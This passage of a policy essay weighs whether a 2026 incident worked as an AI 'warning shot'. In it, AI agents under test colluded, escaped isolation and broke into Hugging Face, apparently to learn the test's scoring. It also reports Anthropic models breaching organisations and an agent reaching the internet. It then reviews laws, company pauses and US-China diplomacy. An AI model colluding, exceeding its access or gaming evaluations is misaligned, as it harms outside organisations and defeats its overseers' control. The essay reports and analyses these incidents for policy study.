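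In 2026, writers who share Yudkowsky and Soares's aim proposed eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely to happen, early enough for people to act, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, it has to cause a backlash against further AI development, and someone must have a response ready. By these standards, an AI-made pandemic would be a poor warning, because scientists might never establish that AI had played a part. An attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but it could lead governments to buy more AI for defence.

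The demand for surprise seems to conflict with the campaigners' advice to prepare people, since someone who has heard for years that AI agents may escape will be less surprised when they do. But people can be both prepared and surprised if they know what an escape would mean but don't expect one yet. Many people were in that position when ChatGPT appeared. They had believed that computers could not hold a conversation, and learned otherwise within a few minutes of using it.

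### Summits, company policies and early laws

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. A year later, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models. Governments therefore began to prepare after a product release that drew wide attention but harmed few people and involved no enemy.

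Both institutes survived, though their purposes changed. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and hostile states, while the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. The British change fits the prediction claim but is weak evidence for it, because the institute had worked on misuse by criminals and hostile states from the start.

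AI companies wrote their first detailed safety policies in the same period. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines these as commitments that depend on what a model can do. A company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and which safeguards it will then add. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it had better protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

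No serious AI accident had happened by then, so the policies show that companies can prepare without a disaster. They are a weaker counterexample to the need for a salient threat than the recombinant DNA guidelines, because the danger was already salient to senior officials. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senators had questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and in July the White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies. A company that published its own policy could also hope to influence or avoid later laws.

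Binding rules also came before the break-in of July 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe several, including California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, contains similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's governor also signed an AI law, SB 315, before the break-in. In Europe, a July 2025 code of practice describes how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act and sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious damage to critical infrastructure.

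China had also begun to plan for AI emergencies. In February 2025 its government put AI security on a list of dangers to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance in September 2025 divided the response to AI incidents into the four stages that China uses for other emergencies, from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues say that most Chinese rules still target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Even so, the government had placed AI within an existing emergency system that did not require it to identify an enemy or wait for an accident.

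These laws mostly require companies to write plans, follow them and report failures. They seldom specify how safe a model has to be. Stronger proposals met resistance. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it then died in the state Senate.

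### The July break-in and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked. Investigators could explain part of what had happened, which supports the hopeful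 view of learning from accidents. But explaining a failure does not fix it, and OpenAI had further trouble within weeks.

The companies responded first. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

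OpenAI paused again after an agent in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether. Teams of agents then tried to break out of its test environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired them and restarted training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its main safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

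These pauses are good evidence that a vivid incident can make companies act quickly without a legal requirement, but they don't show a lasting investment. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a permanent limit on what it may train. The tighter network restrictions and monitoring could matter more if OpenAI keeps them even when they slow its work.

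In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 29 September Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

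Some measures that seem to be responses to incidents had begun before them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But they had already published a draft AI bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so the attack cannot have started their effort, though it may have helped it.

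| Measure | Date | Had work begun before the break-in? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed before the break-in | Yes | Signed law |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | Yes, the sponsors had published a draft bill in June | Not passed, under revision |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | August and September | No | OpenAI resumed training on 1 October |
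| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised in September | The September promises were new | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | Similar voluntary promises dated from 2023 | Voluntary |

### Congress and the voters, October to December

In September a poll by AP and NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In the congressional elections on 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice.

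The exit poll asked about two different things, so it is not clear evidence of a demand for safety rules. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. Someone who voted because of an electricity bill may have given the same answer as someone who feared that AI would escape human control. These polls also do not show how much of the concern was due to the July break-in, since people had many other reasons to dislike AI.

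Members of Congress had several proposals ready. A Senate draft bill in September would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Other members wanted mandatory incident reports, regular independent tests, or a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

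Lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal AI law should replace state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and transparency about risks. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require more reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

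More than two dozen members of the House, from both parties, formed an AI safety caucus. It plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus cannot make rules, but it could keep some members working on AI safety after news coverage fades.

According to AP, by 4 December Congress had passed none of the main safety proposals, and there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. No lasting federal budget for AI safety seems to have followed the break-in either. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had attention and specialists had solutions, but the politics were still unfavourable. The new majority would not take office until January, and Trump opposed rules that might slow the industry.

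### China as the adversary

American politicians often present China as the adversary in AI, and some use the rivalry to argue for developing it quickly. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that the United States would not put on "brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, he claimed that the United States led the world in the technology and rejected any global regulation that might restrain it. He conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

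Competition can also weaken safety promises without government involvement. Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

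If the missing safeguards would take three months to build, a company six months ahead could pause and still be in front, but a company one month ahead would fall behind, and its rival might deploy a system that was no safer. Tan's race model follows this reasoning. The problem doesn't require a foreign enemy, since Anthropic's closest competitors include American companies such as OpenAI. The later pauses show that a company may stop some of its work without a binding pledge, at least for a few weeks.

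Others in Trump's administration treat the rivalry as a reason for caution. On 25 September the White House announced an incident-reporting channel with China and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement with almost the same terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

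Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extended an agreement Xi and President Biden had made in 2024, before the break-in, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

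The two governments have at least recognised a shared danger while competing, which Sears thought rival powers seldom do. So far their agreement is mainly about talking to and warning each other. Like the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl, a channel for reporting incidents could limit the harm from an accident but would not stop either country from building a dangerous system.

Controls on the advanced chips used to train AI offer a rough test of whether having an adversary speeds up government action. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American officials suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.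 A week later it added the woman's former employer, Megaspeed, and six other companies to its list of firms facing export restrictions. According to Lau and colleagues, leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip controls to the year's defence bill.

The government issued a binding rule against a rival within a month of a spy scandal, but almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in it had issued no comparable rule for AI safety. This fits the prediction claim, but the comparison is uneven because the Commerce Department already had the power to restrict exports, whereas most safety proposals need a new law. The department's chip rules also partly affect foreign companies, which have no vote in American elections. The timing alone does not prove that the scandal caused the rule.

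Rivalry with China had not produced consistently strict policy before the scandal either. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped. After Huang resigned in November, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and they did. Commercial interests can evidently weigh against fear of an adversary, as they do against safety.

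Chip controls also do little by themselves to make an AI system safe. They could help indirectly by giving American companies a larger lead over Chinese ones, and so more time to pause. This would work only if the companies used that time for safety, and they would still be under pressure from each other.

### How the July break-in compares with the eight conditions

The break-in met some of the conditions for a successful warning shot clearly and others only in part.

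| Condition | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|
| Likely | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | Unknown, because nobody knows how soon a much more dangerous system could exist |
| Visceral | Weak, since the attack did not visibly disrupt most people's lives |
| Sudden | Partly met. The attack took about three days, but the main facts emerged over six weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly met. Specialists had predicted that agents might escape, but the number that joined in was striking |
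| Attributed to AI | Met, because OpenAI said that its own agents had probably done it |
| Backlash | Partly met. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but the companies soon resumed training |
| Response available | Partly met. State laws and federal drafts existed, but lawmakers disagreed about them |

The break-in's greatest strength as a warning was that its cause could be established. In the imaginary hospital disaster, people never agree on the cause, but after the break-in the company responsible investigated and published a report, and outside evaluators examined what its agents had done. An attack by a criminal who used AI might have left much more doubt, and people might have blamed the criminal rather than the technology.

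People who read about the July attack could reasonably be alarmed, but its greatest weakness as a warning was probably that most people felt no effects. Binding rules followed the Colonial Pipeline attack within weeks, but that attack left some drivers without petrol, and few people outside the industry depend on Hugging Face as drivers depend on petrol.

The backlash condition is stricter than preparedness requires. Its proponents want to stop the development of superintelligence, so they need an event that turns the public against the technology. A government can require audits or incident reports while most voters still like AI, just as passengers support aviation safety without wanting to ground every plane. The break-in could therefore lead to better preparation even without a backlash. The conditions also come from reasoning about a few possible events rather than from statistics, so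 an event could meet most of them without prompting a response.

It is too early to tell whether the response will last, because less than five months had passed since the break-in by early December 2026. Five months after the Bhopal gas leak, the United States had none of the federal rules that eventually followed, so anyone who judged the response then would have missed most of it.

Early activity can also make preparation look more lasting than it is, since a quick response may fade, as flood insurance sales and the White House pandemic office did. AI companies have not yet had to keep the promises they made in September through a year without incidents, or when an outside evaluator objects to a profitable release. If evaluators still have access in 2029, and a company has delayed an important model because of what they found, that would be much better evidence of lasting investment than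 any pause in 2026.
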